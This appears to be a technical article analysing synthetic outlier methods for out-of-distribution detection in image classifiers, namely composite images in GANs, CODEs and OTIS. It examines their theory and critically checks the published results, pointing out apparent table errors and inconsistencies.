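| Share of composites among the fakes | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 18.64 | 16.61 | 14.95 | 12.61 | 13.01 |

Combining several kinds of alteration gave 16.24, worse than any of the cut-and-paste methods alone. Training also taught the discriminator to tell a photograph from its jigsaw version. The typical difference between their scores rose from near zero to about 10 on the discriminator's raw output scale, which corresponds to odds of roughly 22,000 to 1.

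### Does the generator still learn the right distribution?

Adding composites to the fakes could in principle make the generator learn the wrong distribution. Sinha and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and network capacity, the best generator still reproduces $p$ exactly if the supports of $p$ and $\overline{P}$ are disjoint, meaning that no image can come from both.

The proof covers a whole family of measures of the difference between two distributions, the f-divergences. Each one uses a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$. For any generator,

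$$D_f(p \,\|\, \lambda G + (1-\lambda)\overline{P}) \geq \lambda f(1/\lambda) + (1-\lambda) f(0)$$

The second term on the right comes from the composites. The distribution of real images assigns them zero probability, so their contribution does not depend on the generator. The first term comes from everything else, where Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound that a generator matching $p$ reaches.

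The premise that real and fake images have disjoint supports clearly holds in one experiment. The real images all had exactly six coloured dots, but an ordinary generator trained on them produced anywhere from two to eight. The fakes were images with four, five or seven dots, so none of them could also be a real image. When trained with these fakes, the generator kept to six dots.

The premise is less certain for composites. Two halves of clear sky can join into an ordinary picture of sky, and the top of a 9 on the bottom of a 6 can make an 8. Suppose that 1% of digit composites look like real 8s, that 10% of real digits are 8s, and that composites make up 75% of the fakes. Of every 10,000 fakes, 2,500 come from the generator and 75 are composites that look like 8s, so 2,575 look like real digits. The ideal generator makes the mix of digits among these 2,575 match the real data, so about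 258 must be 8s. The composites already supply 75, so the generator makes only 183, or 7.3% of its output instead of 10%. A small overlap can therefore make one kind of real image noticeably too rare in the generator's output.

Sinha and colleagues attribute flipping's FID of 124.32 to its complete violation of the premise, but this explanation is incomplete. If mirrored photographs were as common as the originals, the fakes would match the real images if and only if the generator's output did, so the ideal generator would still be correct. The failure probably comes from training. When most of the fakes are as realistic as the real images, the discriminator has little to learn from, and with a limited dataset it may memorise which way each training photograph faces.

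### Composites as mismatches

Sinha and colleagues also use composites in contrastive learning, which trains a network to produce useful features without labels. In the usual version, the network has to match an image to its own features among those of many other images. They add composites to the wrong answers, which makes the task harder. The only target for our picture is then that its features should not match those of any real photograph.

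A second theorem shows that if the distributions of real images and composites have disjoint supports, the best possible network puts the two kinds of image in separate regions of feature space. Jigsaw images did end up much farther from their originals than they did with ordinary training.

Sinha and colleagues tested the features by training a linear classifier on them. Jigsaw images raised accuracy from 91.20% to 91.66% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.63% to 70.17% on CIFAR-100. Stitched images raised it to 91.59% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it to 69.21% on CIFAR-100. These effects are small, and separating composites from photographs matters less for telling classes apart than for generating realistic images.

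### Combining CutMix labels with suppression

A network can't match both targets for the dog-ship picture, because one sets the probability of dog at 0.5 and the other at 0.1. But when the network makes the most common mistake, such as predicting 0.91 for dog, both losses lower the dog score and raise the ship score. They push the dog score in opposite directions only when its probability is between 0.1 and 0.5.

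If both losses have equal weight, the best prediction is the average of the two targets, which is 0.3 for dog, 0.3 for ship and 0.05 for each other class. This is mathematically consistent but hard to interpret, because it assigns a total probability of 0.4 to eight classes that contributed nothing to the picture, yet still rates dog and ship as more likely than the rest.

It makes more sense to use the two targets on different kinds of image. CutMix labels suit a photograph with a small pasted rectangle, where most of the original object remains, while suppression suits a composite of four classes in which viewers recognize none of them.

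Images near the border between the two groups can look very similar. Yun and colleagues tested a version of CutMix with a fixed patch of 16 by 16 pixels. If the patch comes from a truck and lands in the corner of a cat photograph, the target is 0.75 cat and 0.25 truck. A CODEs composite can have the same seams, with three quarters from cats and one from a truck, but its target is 0.1 for every class. The images differ only in that the three cat quarters of the CODEs composite normally come from different photographs. A network trained on both would have to check whether the quarters fit together as parts of one photograph, which could be useful to learn but is hard with images this small. Requiring four different classes for every suppressed composite would avoid the problem.

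When Tang and colleagues use CODEs to improve accuracy, they also give composites their own batch normalisation layers, separate from those used for photographs. These layers, which many networks contain, rescale internal values according to their average and spread over a batch of images. Tang and colleagues call the separation critical for consistent improvement. It could also reduce the conflict between CutMix labels and suppression, because the network would process the two kinds of picture slightly differently. But an unfamiliar photograph would go through the ordinary layers at test time, so some of what the network learned from suppressed composites might not carry over.

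Another option is to use ten outputs to estimate what the picture contains, with a target of 0.5 dog and 0.5 ship, and an independent output to estimate whether it is a composite. Both targets could then be correct at once. TagFog's extra class doesn't allow this because it shares one softmax with the other classes, so giving it a probability of 1 leaves nothing for dog or ship. Even with an independent output, the confidence on our picture would stay at 50%, so a system would have to rely on that output to reject the picture, and the output could succeed in training by detecting seams.

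The main papers on CutMix and CODEs don't test the two targets together, so it is unclear whether combining them would keep both the accuracy gains from CutMix and the lower confidence from CODEs.

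## Making composites look more like training images

A raw composite has straight seams, and a network that detects them can assign every class a probability of 10% without learning anything else about unfamiliar pictures. In *CODEs*, Tang and colleagues therefore pass each composite, called a seed example, through a generative network to produce a CODE (Chamfer out-of-distribution example). A CODE should look more like a training photograph than its seed does but still belong to no class. These aims eventually conflict, because an image that looks enough like the training photographs will belong to one of their classes.

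### Why easy outliers teach little

The suppression loss changes a network most where the network is most confident. Its slope with respect to the score of class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L_{sup}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \frac{1}{K}$$

If a ten-class network assigns an outlier a 91% probability for its top class, the slope for that class is 0.81. If the probability is 12%, the slope is only 0.02, so training on the image barely changes the network.

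*ATOM* (2020) makes a similar argument in statistical terms. It models easy outliers as points from a very wide bell curve. Most of these points lie far from the boundary that a detector has to learn, and the paper argues that they may not provide enough information to identify a good detector. It proposes training an intermediate detector, keeping only the outliers close to that detector's boundary, and training again.

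Some experimental evidence supports this. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) trained two CIFAR-100 networks with different outliers. Generated images designed to resemble CIFAR-100 worked best, followed by CIFAR-10 photographs and then house numbers, and all three were better than no outliers. But house numbers differ from CIFAR-100 in colour, texture and subject as well as in overall closeness. Tang and colleagues raise this objection to comparing outside collections, and want to vary closeness while keeping everything else fixed.

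They call the outliers they are looking for effective OOD examples. The definition combines their label-based notion of OOD with the limit on distance:

$$S_{eo} = \{x \in \mathcal{A} \setminus \mathcal{I} \mid D(P_{\mathcal{I}}, P_{eo}) \leq \delta\}$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all images, $\mathcal{I}$ the images that a trained label fits, and $P_{eo}$ the distribution of the set $S_{eo}$ itself. The distance condition doesn't mention $x$, so no single image is effective or ineffective by itself. A few pictures of pure noise could be in the set as long as the others were close enough.

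The definition also works only for some choices of $D$. It fails when $D$ is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of images. No image is both inside and outside $\mathcal{I}$, so the two distributions never overlap. Their total variation is therefore always 1, the maximum, and no collection of outliers could qualify.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, so it can be small even when the two don't overlap. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) illustrates this with points spread evenly along two parallel lines. If the lines are 0.01 apart, the Wasserstein distance is 0.01, but the total variation is still 1. By this kind of distance, a set of images can be close to the training data and still be entirely outside the trained classes.

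### The Chamfer network

The generative network is an autoencoder, in which an encoder turns an image into a code and a decoder turns the code back into an image. For 32 by 32 colour images, the encoder's four convolutional layers reduce the 3,072 input values to 2,048, arranged in a 2 by 2 grid with 512 values in each cell. The decoder has the same layers in reverse. An ordinary autoencoder learns to reproduce its input pixel by pixel, but this one has two other losses.

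The first comes from a second network, the critic, which gives every image a score:

$$L_{WD} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_x}[Dis(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x} \sim P_{\hat{x}}}[Dis(\hat{x})]$$

This is the average score of the training images minus the average score of the autoencoder's outputs. The critic is trained to make the difference large, and the autoencoder is trained to make it small by producing images that score more like the training images.

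For this to measure distance, the critic's scores for two images must not differ by more than the images do. The largest difference in average score such a critic can achieve is then the Wasserstein distance. In an example from *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026), one distribution always gives 0 and the other always gives 10. A permitted critic can separate their scores by at most 10, which is also how far the probability has to move. Tang and colleagues enforce the limit by penalizing the critic's slope, but their printed formula omits the penalty.

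The second loss compares the output $\hat{x}$ with the seed $\bar{x}$ that it came from:

$$L_{CD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \min_j d_{ij} + \sum_j \min_i d_{ij}\right]$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the squared difference between the colour of pixel $i$ in the output and that of pixel $j$ in the seed, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all seeds. The first sum adds up the squared difference between each output pixel and the seed pixel closest to it in colour, wherever that pixel is in the picture. The second sum does the same for each seed pixel, comparing it with the output pixels. The total therefore increases if the output contains a colour that the seed lacks or leaves out one that the seed has, but not if colours only move around. Tang and colleagues describe the permitted outputs as a "pixel rearranged space".

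The complete loss is

$$L = \alpha L_{WD} + L_{CD}, \qquad \alpha = 10^{-5}$$

The weight on the Wasserstein loss is tiny. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and the critic satisfies its limit exactly, two images of 32 by 32 pixels are at most $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ apart, so the weighted loss can't exceed 0.00055. The Chamfer loss reaches that value when its 2,048 pixel comparisons are off by about an eighth of one brightness step, with 255 steps between black and white. If the code follows the printed formulas, the Wasserstein loss therefore mainly affects the choice among images with nearly the same colours as the seed, of which there are a great many because the pixels can be in any position.

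### What the Chamfer loss protects

Tang and colleagues give two reasons why CODEs remain OOD. The first is that the seeds are OOD and the Chamfer loss maintains their "pixel-level statistics".

The Chamfer loss preserves the list of colours in an image but not how often each one occurs. For example, two grey images of four pixels each could be {0, 0, 0, 1} and {0, 1, 1, 1}, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Every pixel has a match of the same colour in the other image, so all eight differences are zero, and so is the loss. Yet the first image has an average brightness of 0.25 and the second 0.75.

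This weakness is well known in work on three-dimensional shapes, where the Chamfer distance is a standard way to compare two sets of points. *Density-aware Chamfer Distance as a Comprehensive Metric for Point Cloud Completion* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2021) calls it "usually insensitive to mismatched local density", and *GeoCD* (2025) lists the lack of one-to-one matching among the Chamfer distance's known limitations. With one-to-one matching, the two grey images would be 2 apart, because two black pixels would have to turn white.

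One-to-one matching would preserve how often each colour appears, but still not where. A jigsaw version of a dog photograph contains the same pixels as the original, so an autoencoder given the jigsaw could output the intact dog without penalty under either version of the loss.

For a composite of four photographs, this would require a real photograph with nearly the same colours. The requirement is very easy to meet with handwritten digits, one of the datasets that Tang and colleagues use, because nearly every digit image consists of a black background, white strokes and some greys along the edges. An intact 7 therefore comes close to satisfying the Chamfer loss for almost any composite of digits. The requirement is harder to meet with colour photographs, because four unrelated pictures usually contain a wider mix of colours than one picture does, and this unusual mix is the only trace of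 splicing that the loss preserves.

The best argument for calling a composite OOD rests on how its patches are arranged. Its colours are ordinary, because every pixel of a seed comes from a training photograph. A loss that preserves the colours but lets the arrangement change therefore gives little support to the claim that the output is still OOD.

### The trouble with complete success

The Wasserstein distance is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If the first loss reached zero, CODEs would show dogs and ships as often and as clearly as training photographs do, and they would be ID under both the label-based and source-based definitions.

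CODEs that a network couldn't tell from photographs would also be harmful. Since CODEs make up half of the training images, a ten-class network would then do best by averaging the targets for photographs and CODEs. It would give a clear photograph of a cat 55% for cat and 5% for each other class.

The second reason in *CODEs* is that the generative network won't match the training distribution. Tang and colleagues argue that this is hard for a network of this kind, and that the Chamfer loss makes it harder. The prediction is reasonable, but it means that CODEs are OOD only because the network falls short of its training objective. With a more capable network or a larger $\alpha$, the outliers could get worse.

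Other methods train the generator to stop short of matching the training images. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) also trains a generator against a discriminator, but adds a loss that is lowest when a classifier gives the generated image equal class probabilities. The adversarial loss pulls the images towards the training data while the added loss pushes them away from the known classes, so they should end up at the edge of the training distribution.

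Dai, Yang and colleagues (2017) reach a related conclusion in *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN* for classifiers trained on both labelled and unlabelled images. Their classifier has an extra class for generated images, and they show theoretically that good classification requires a generator that does not match the data.

Synthetic outliers can lie close to the in-distribution data without covering its whole boundary. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) tried the joint training of generator and classifier on an example small enough to plot. After much tuning, the generated points ended up close to the in-distribution data but covered only part of the boundary. The same could be true of CODEs, and an average distance between distributions might not reveal it.

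A simpler way to keep a generator from succeeding is to stop its training early. *Fake It Till You Make It* (2022) does this with a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in many small steps, and chooses the stopping point by the FID of the generated images. The FID falls fairly smoothly as a diffusion model trains, but the paper reports that it oscillates for generative adversarial networks, such as the Chamfer network, so stopping them early doesn't reliably give useful outliers.

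*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) calls the right stopping point vital for keeping the outliers outside the distribution. But when it replaced the diffusion model with a much cruder source of outliers, a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the normal images, average performance rose by about 0.2%. The method is designed to rely little on its outliers, so this result doesn't directly apply to a classifier that trains on them half of the time, but it does show that more realistic outliers are not always better.

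### Distance and confidence, as measured

Tang and colleagues measured the FID between the original images and each of two sets, the seeds and the CODEs. They also measured the MMC of an ordinary ResNet-18 on each set. The ResNet-18 had not trained on either one.

| Measure | Images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | Seeds | 50.49 | 48.83 | 83.51 |
| FID | CODEs | 36.53 | 36.53 | 77.94 |
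| MMC | Seeds | 72.53% | 38.90% | 72.37% |
| MMC | CODEs | 74.84% | 40.20% | 78.74% |

The generative network brought the composites closer to the training images, by 28% for CIFAR-10, 25% for CIFAR-100 and 7% for house numbers. The two CIFAR values for CODEs are the same to two decimal places, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. The network did not match the training distribution, since an FID of 36.53 is far from zero.

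The classifier's confidence rose on all three datasets, but not in proportion to the drop in FID. House numbers had the smallest drop in FID but by far the largest rise in confidence, at 6.4 points compared with 2.3 for CIFAR-10.

Tang and colleagues take the higher confidence as a sign that CODEs are harder outliers, but it could also mean that some of them now show a recognisable class. On CIFAR-10, the originals have an MMC of 98.40%. If about 9% of the composites had turned into ordinary pictures of animals and vehicles and the rest had not changed, the average would have risen from 72.53% to the observed 74.84%. There is no reason to think this happened, and Tang and colleagues recognised no category in the examples they looked at, but neither FID nor average confidence can rule it out.

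The FID also doesn't show what the network changed. Seams are the most obvious difference between a composite and a photograph, so softening them might account for much of the improvement. A useful control would be to blend the patch edges by averaging, without a generative network, and measure the FID again.

Tang and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether closeness to the training images is what makes an outlier useful. The Wasserstein loss has so little weight that the network's outputs change gradually, so they saved the CIFAR-100 network after 200, 400, 800, 1,200, 1,600 and 1,800 rounds of training. They made CODEs with each version and trained a separate ResNet-18 on each set. For the most part, classifiers trained on CODEs with a lower FID were less confident on OOD images. This relation was stronger when the OOD images came from other photo collections than when they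 were noise.

This comparison is much better controlled than one between CIFAR-10 and house numbers as outliers. All six sets of CODEs come from the same kind of seed, with the same classes and similar colours, so a difference in subject can't explain the trend. Confidence on ordinary CIFAR-100 images stayed mostly the same, which suggests that the classifiers could still tell CODEs from photographs and that the generative network was far from making the two indistinguishable.

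However, anything else that changes steadily during training would produce the same trend. Later versions may give sharper images, softer seams or more accurate colours, and the experiment can't separate their effects from that of distance. Six classifiers on one dataset is also a small sample, because confidence on OOD images varies a good deal between training runs.

The trend also can't continue down to an FID of zero, where the CODEs would effectively be training images and the classifier would learn to give ordinary photographs low confidence. The benefit must therefore turn into harm somewhere below 36. The six versions stop before that point, so they don't show where it is.

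### OTIS: mixing codes instead of patches

In 2026, Keke Tang, who also led *CODEs*, and a largely new group of co-authors proposed a different kind of outlier called OTIS, for optimal transport-induced OOD samples. They list class mixing, with *CODEs* as the example, among methods that rely on rules of thumb. They argue that these methods lack a theoretical basis and don't deliberately target the ambiguous regions between classes, where they expect overconfidence to be most likely.

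OTIS first turns each training image into a code with an autoencoder, using 256 numbers for small images. It then solves an optimal transport problem, assigning evenly spread random points to the codes so that every code receives the same share of points and the total squared distance between points and their codes is as small as possible. The solution divides the space into cells, one for each training image, and the assignment jumps from one code to another wherever two cells meet.

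Suppose each code is a single number, four training images have the codes 1, 2, 8 and 9, and the random points are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The optimal assignment keeps the order, so the first quarter of the points goes to 1, the second to 2, the third to 8 and the last to 9. The largest jump is at 0.5, where the assignment goes from 2 to 8. OTIS makes outliers at large jumps like this one.

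The cells on either side are centred at 0.375 and 0.625. A random point at 0.45 is 0.075 from one centre and 0.175 from the other. Weighting each code by the inverse of its distance gives 70% to the code 2 and 30% to the code 8, so the new code is 3.8. No training image has a code near that value. The decoder turns the new code into an image, and the classifier trains on it with the same equal-probability target as CODEs.

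Tang and colleagues (2026) use codes of 256 numbers each. They measure each jump by the angle between the two codes and keep the 10% of boundaries with the largest angles. The rest works as in the example. Each outlier is a weighted average of two training images in a compressed space, and the solution to the transport problem determines which two images to mix and by how much.

OTIS doesn't use class labels when choosing which images to mix. A sleeping black cat and a white cat in snow could have very different codes, so OTIS could mix them. If it paired CIFAR-10 images at random, one pair in ten would share a class. Choosing large angles probably lowers that share, but the procedure doesn't exclude same-class pairs, whereas the splicing rule in *CODEs* at least requires two different classes.

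An image that mixes different classes may still belong to one or more of them. Tang and colleagues (2026) describe their ImageNet outputs as having mixed or blurred features of several classes, such as dog and cat. A viewer might give such a picture two labels instead of none. This fits their aim of producing ambiguous images, but the 2021 argument treated composites as OOD because they had no class.

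To compare OTIS with earlier outliers, they measured the FID of each kind to CIFAR-10 and the confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier on it. These are some of the results:

| Images | FID to CIFAR-10 | MMC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 itself | 0.00 | 97.98% |
| OTIS | 2.45 | 91.29% |
| CODEs | 3.18 | 88.84% |
| Tiny web images (Outlier Exposure) | 5.73 | 84.70% |
| Noise and scrambled pixels | 7.25 | 87.39% |
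| Noise altered to raise confidence | 7.49 | 99.98% |

OTIS is closer to the training images than CODEs are, but the 2026 paper's FID values are on a different scale from those of 2021, when CODEs for CIFAR-10 scored 36.53. Even noise and scrambled pixels score only 7.25 in the 2026 table, while composites of real photographs scored 50.49 in 2021. The 2026 paper gives no FID settings that would explain the difference, so only comparisons within its table are meaningful.

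The last row also shows that an outlier can be hard without being close to the training images, although the argument for effective OOD examples treats these two properties as one. Noise altered to raise confidence is the farthest from CIFAR-10, yet the network classifies it with almost full confidence, so the suppression loss has a lot to correct.

Ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs (first row) have the lowest FID and a higher MMC than OTIS, but they would be useless as outliers. A low FID and high confidence are therefore good signs only for images that are known to show no class. The published evidence that CODEs and OTIS images show no class consists of example pictures and the researchers' own descriptions of them.

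## What training on composites achieves

In *CODEs*, Tang and colleagues replaced half of each training set with CODEs and applied the suppression loss to them. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers, and LeNet, a much smaller network, on digits and clothing. In a second version, they hardened each CODE by searching its neighbourhood for the image that made the network most confident and training on that image.

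The table gives the MMC in percent. High values are good in the two rows marked ID, and low values are good everywhere else.

| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary training | CODEs | Hardened CODEs | Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 (ID) | 97.04 | 97.15 | 96.77 | 88.87 |
| | House numbers | 73.38 | 62.37 | 47.18 | 10.48 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 79.47 | 70.14 | 59.52 | 21.62 |
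| | Classrooms | 73.38 | 64.11 | 53.67 | 10.56 |
| | Scrambled pixels | 69.24 | 10.27 | 10.89 | 13.37 |
| | Uniform noise | 99.49 | 65.30 | 10.00 | 10.35 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 (ID) | 80.54 | 82.21 | 80.77 | 59.55 |
| | House numbers | 61.15 | 44.34 | 32.50 | 3.96 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 52.13 | 52.82 | 49.10 | 15.56 |
| | Classrooms | 53.19 | 51.33 | 48.01 | 3.10 |
| | Scrambled pixels | 61.40 | 19.96 | 14.92 | 10.94 |
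| | Uniform noise | 59.62 | 1.77 | 1.00 | 2.03 |

Training with CODEs made the CIFAR-10 network 9 to 11 points less confident on unfamiliar photographs, a larger drop than training on noise achieved. CEDA, which suppresses confidence on random noise and scrambled images, left the same network 72.46% confident on house numbers and 80.54% confident on CIFAR-100. Even with CODEs, the network's confidence on these pictures was still above 60%, while a ten-class network should be near 10%.

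The CIFAR-100 network improved clearly on only one of the three photographic sets, house numbers. Its confidence did not fall on CIFAR-10 photographs, the set most similar to its training data.

Outlier Exposure with web images lowered confidence far more than CODEs did, but it also increased error. The CIFAR-100 network's confidence on its own test images dropped by 21 points, and its error rose from 23.34% to 25.51%, compared with 23.22% with CODEs. For CIFAR-10, the error was 5.38% with ordinary training, 5.58% with CODEs and 5.75% with Outlier Exposure.

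Hardening the CODEs lowered the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on house numbers by another 15 points, more than plain CODEs had. The search alone can't explain this, because ACET, which runs the same kind of search starting from noise, only lowered confidence to 70.69%. Searching from a composite seems to find more useful images than searching from noise.

### How much of this is due to splicing

Tang and colleagues also trained classifiers on raw composites, without the generative network, and reported the average MMC over the five OOD sets in the table above. For ordinary training, the preprint lists 78.99% under CIFAR-100 and 57.50% under CIFAR-10. These numbers appear to be swapped, because averaging the detailed results, which the paper doesn't do, gives 78.99% for the CIFAR-10 network and 57.50% for the CIFAR-100 one.

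With that correction, the results are:

| Training | CIFAR-10 network | CIFAR-100 network | House-number network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.99 | 57.50 | 70.95 |
| Raw composites | 58.08 | 50.23 | 59.67 |
| CODEs | 54.44 | 43.64 | 51.62 |

The paper's text supports this reading. It describes raw composites as an improvement over ordinary training, but in the uncorrected table they raise the CIFAR-10 network's average from 57.50% to 58.08%. Swapping the raw-composite row too would make raw composites better than CODEs on CIFAR-10, which would also contradict the text.

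On the corrected figures, raw composites account for 85% of the total drop for the CIFAR-10 network, 52% for the CIFAR-100 network and 58% for the house-number network. The generative network would then account for the rest.

The last two percentages are uncertain. The detailed results for CODEs average 54.44% for the CIFAR-10 network, which matches the printed figure. But they average 34.04% for CIFAR-100 and 39.51% for house numbers, well below the printed 43.64% and 51.62%. With the lower values, the share due to raw composites falls to about a third for those two networks.

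A more serious problem is that two of the five OOD sets are noise. For the CIFAR-10 network, these two sets account for 76% of the drop in average confidence from ordinary training to training with CODEs. The paper doesn't break down the results for raw composites by test set. Raw composites could have produced their average of 58.08% without any effect on photographs if mean confidence on the noise sets fell to about 32%. This is plausible, since it fell to 38% with CODEs. The experiment therefore shows that raw composites lower average confidence across the five sets, but not that they lower it on photographs.

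The mismatch between the printed and detailed averages also weakens the comparison of grid sizes, because the best and worst grids differed by less than 5 points. If 34.04% and 43.64% come from two training runs of the same method, repeating a run can change the result twice as much as changing the grid does.

### The 2026 comparison

When Tang and colleagues (2026) introduced OTIS, they trained new networks with CODEs for comparison. The MMC values in percent were:

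| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary training | CODEs | OTIS | Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 (ID) | 97.98 | 93.46 | 95.46 | 96.80 |
| | House numbers | 84.22 | 72.35 | 13.18 | 55.82 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 85.98 | 74.69 | 64.79 | 80.94 |
| | Classrooms | 77.18 | 51.64 | 30.36 | 68.61 |
| | Textures | 86.28 | 61.32 | 48.75 | 67.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 (ID) | 82.96 | 87.76 | 83.90 | 84.02 |
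| | House numbers | 48.27 | 66.11 | 9.30 | 52.57 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 56.34 | 68.96 | 61.88 | 65.01 |
| | Classrooms | 55.01 | 41.85 | 40.64 | 50.11 |
| | Textures | 57.42 | 63.77 | 55.89 | 60.66 |

For the CIFAR-10 network, CODEs again lowered confidence on every photographic set, by at least as much as in 2021. For the CIFAR-100 network, they raised the MMC on house numbers by 18 points, whereas in 2021 they had lowered it by 17. Confidence on CIFAR-10 photographs rose by 13 points. CODEs also reduced accuracy more than before, with the error rising from 5.79% to 7.73% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.03% to 25.68% on CIFAR-100.

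Training settings are the most likely cause, because Outlier Exposure's results changed in the same way, and a faulty reimplementation of CODEs wouldn't affect them. In 2021, Outlier Exposure cut the CIFAR-100 network's confidence on house numbers from 61.15% to 3.96%, but in 2026 it raised that confidence from 48.27% to 52.57%. The 2026 experiments follow the default configuration of an earlier method, CCU, but the paper doesn't test which setting makes the difference.

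Researchers who promote a new method may put less effort into tuning the old ones. This is less of a concern than usual here, because Keke Tang led both papers and two of his co-authors also worked on both, so the team knew CODEs well. But the newest method in each paper was their own, so they still had more reason to tune it.

Parts of the 2026 table also look like copying errors. For the house-number network trained with CODEs, the MMC is 61.09% on CIFAR-10 and 54.09% on CIFAR-100, exactly as in 2021, although the values for ordinary training in the same rows differ from those in 2021. In the noise row, six of the nine methods have the same value to two decimal places as they do on ordinary house-number test images, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

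The two papers together support a modest drop in confidence for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100, they don't even agree on the direction of the effect.

They also report opposite effects on ImageNet accuracy. Tang and colleagues (2021) reported that CODEs raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.15% to 77.12%, and that of a ResNet-18 from 69.76% to 71.06%. In the 2026 results, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.13% to 72.29%. The ResNet-50 baselines are nearly identical, so the difference must come from how the training used CODEs.

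Batch normalisation is a plausible explanation. The 2021 paper's accuracy experiments used separate normalisation layers for CODEs, and the 2026 paper does not mention doing so. With shared layers, the network rescales photographs using averages computed partly from composites. But the 2021 paper reports only accuracy for its ImageNet networks, not their confidence on unfamiliar images, so neither paper shows an ImageNet network with both higher accuracy and lower OOD confidence.

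### What OTIS achieved

OTIS lowered the CIFAR-10 network's mean maximum confidence on house numbers from 84.22% to 13.18%, close to the ideal 10%. This confidence stayed between 13% and 25% when Tang and colleagues (2026) tried another distribution for the random points and autoencoders with fewer or more layers. Averaging two images, or their codes, without using the transport map to select pairs left the network clearly more confident on OOD images than OTIS did.

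Pictures closer to the training classes remained difficult. The CIFAR-10 network was still 64.79% confident on CIFAR-100, and the CIFAR-100 network was more confident on CIFAR-10 than it was with ordinary training.

In the paper's own results, OTIS raised the error from 5.79% to 7.52% on CIFAR-10 (30% more mistakes), from 23.03% to 27.73% on CIFAR-100, and from 23.87% to 26.43% on ImageNet. The paper nonetheless describes OTIS as not sacrificing accuracy.

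On ImageNet, OTIS also raised the network's average confidence on familiar photographs from 79.70% to 88.93%, which the paper counts as an advantage. But accuracy fell from 76.13% to 73.57%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 3.6 to 15.4 points. By this measure, OTIS made the network much more overconfident on familiar images, although the method is meant to reduce overconfidence on unfamiliar ones.

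The calibration results in the same paper conflict with this. Expected calibration error is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of images with similar confidence. It can't be smaller than the overall gap, because positive and negative gaps don't cancel. The paper reports an error of 2.71 points for OTIS on ImageNet, far below the minimum of 15.4. The figures may come from different networks or include an adjustment that the paper doesn't mention.

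The 2021 results contain a smaller conflict of the same kind. The calibration error on CIFAR-10 fell from 3.3 to 0.8 points with CODEs, but the network's average confidence was 2.7 points above its accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the calibration error fell from 8.1 to 5.9 points in the 2021 results but rose from 6.1 to 11.5 in the 2026 results.

Tang and colleagues (2026) also tested corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs as OOD images. OTIS reduced confidence on them from 93.21% to 70.78%. Most of these photographs presumably still show a CIFAR-10 class, such as a dog or a ship, so they count as ID under the label-based definition in *CODEs*. Lower confidence is useful when the network misclassifies a corrupted photograph but harmful when it classifies one correctly, and Tang and colleagues don't report how often each happens.

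### Lower confidence without better separation

Tang and colleagues (2026) also measured detection, with confidence itself as the score. The table compares ordinary training with CODEs. All values are percentages.

| Network | OOD set | MMC | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 84.22 → 72.35 | 59.51 → 72.23 | 91.29 → 86.67 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 85.98 → 74.69 | 64.99 → 74.32 | 88.35 → 83.77 |
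| | Classrooms | 77.18 → 51.64 | 45.27 → 35.25 | 93.80 → 94.57 |
| | Textures | 86.28 → 61.32 | 66.49 → 51.54 | 88.50 → 90.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 48.27 → 66.11 | 71.39 → 82.08 | 84.15 → 89.82 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 56.34 → 68.96 | 79.49 → 82.42 | 78.61 → 76.23 |

The CIFAR-10 network became 12 points less confident on house numbers, but worse at distinguishing them from CIFAR-10 photographs. Its confidence on those photographs also fell, from 97.98% to 93.46%. If most of that fall came from a minority of unusual photographs, the threshold that accepts 95% of all the photographs would have to be much lower, and it would accept more house numbers too.

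The CIFAR-100 network showed the reverse on house numbers. Its confidence on them rose by 18 points and its FPR95 got worse, but its AUROC improved. The ranking of house numbers against CIFAR-100 images therefore improved on average, but not near the threshold used for FPR95.

With OTIS, the CIFAR-10 network's FPR95 on house numbers fell from 59.51% to 1.21%. On CIFAR-100 photographs, confidence dropped by 21 points, but FPR95 was almost unchanged at 63.38%, and AUROC fell slightly, from 88.35% to 87.19%.

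On ImageNet, CODEs made the network less confident on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, but raised FPR95 from 52.77% to 56.38%. The same happened on SUN, a set of scenes, where FPR95 rose from 68.58% to 70.23%. On the other three OOD sets, CODEs lowered FPR95 by 1.6 to 3.5 points.

Some of the 2026 detection figures contradict each other. For the CIFAR-100 network with OTIS, FPR95 on noise is 28.20% and AUROC is 61.93%. This FPR95 means that 95% of the ID images score above the threshold and 71.8% of the noise images score below it. At least 0.95 × 0.718 = 68.2% of the pairs of ID and noise images are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC must be at least 68.2%. Given this error, the small differences in these tables deserve little weight.

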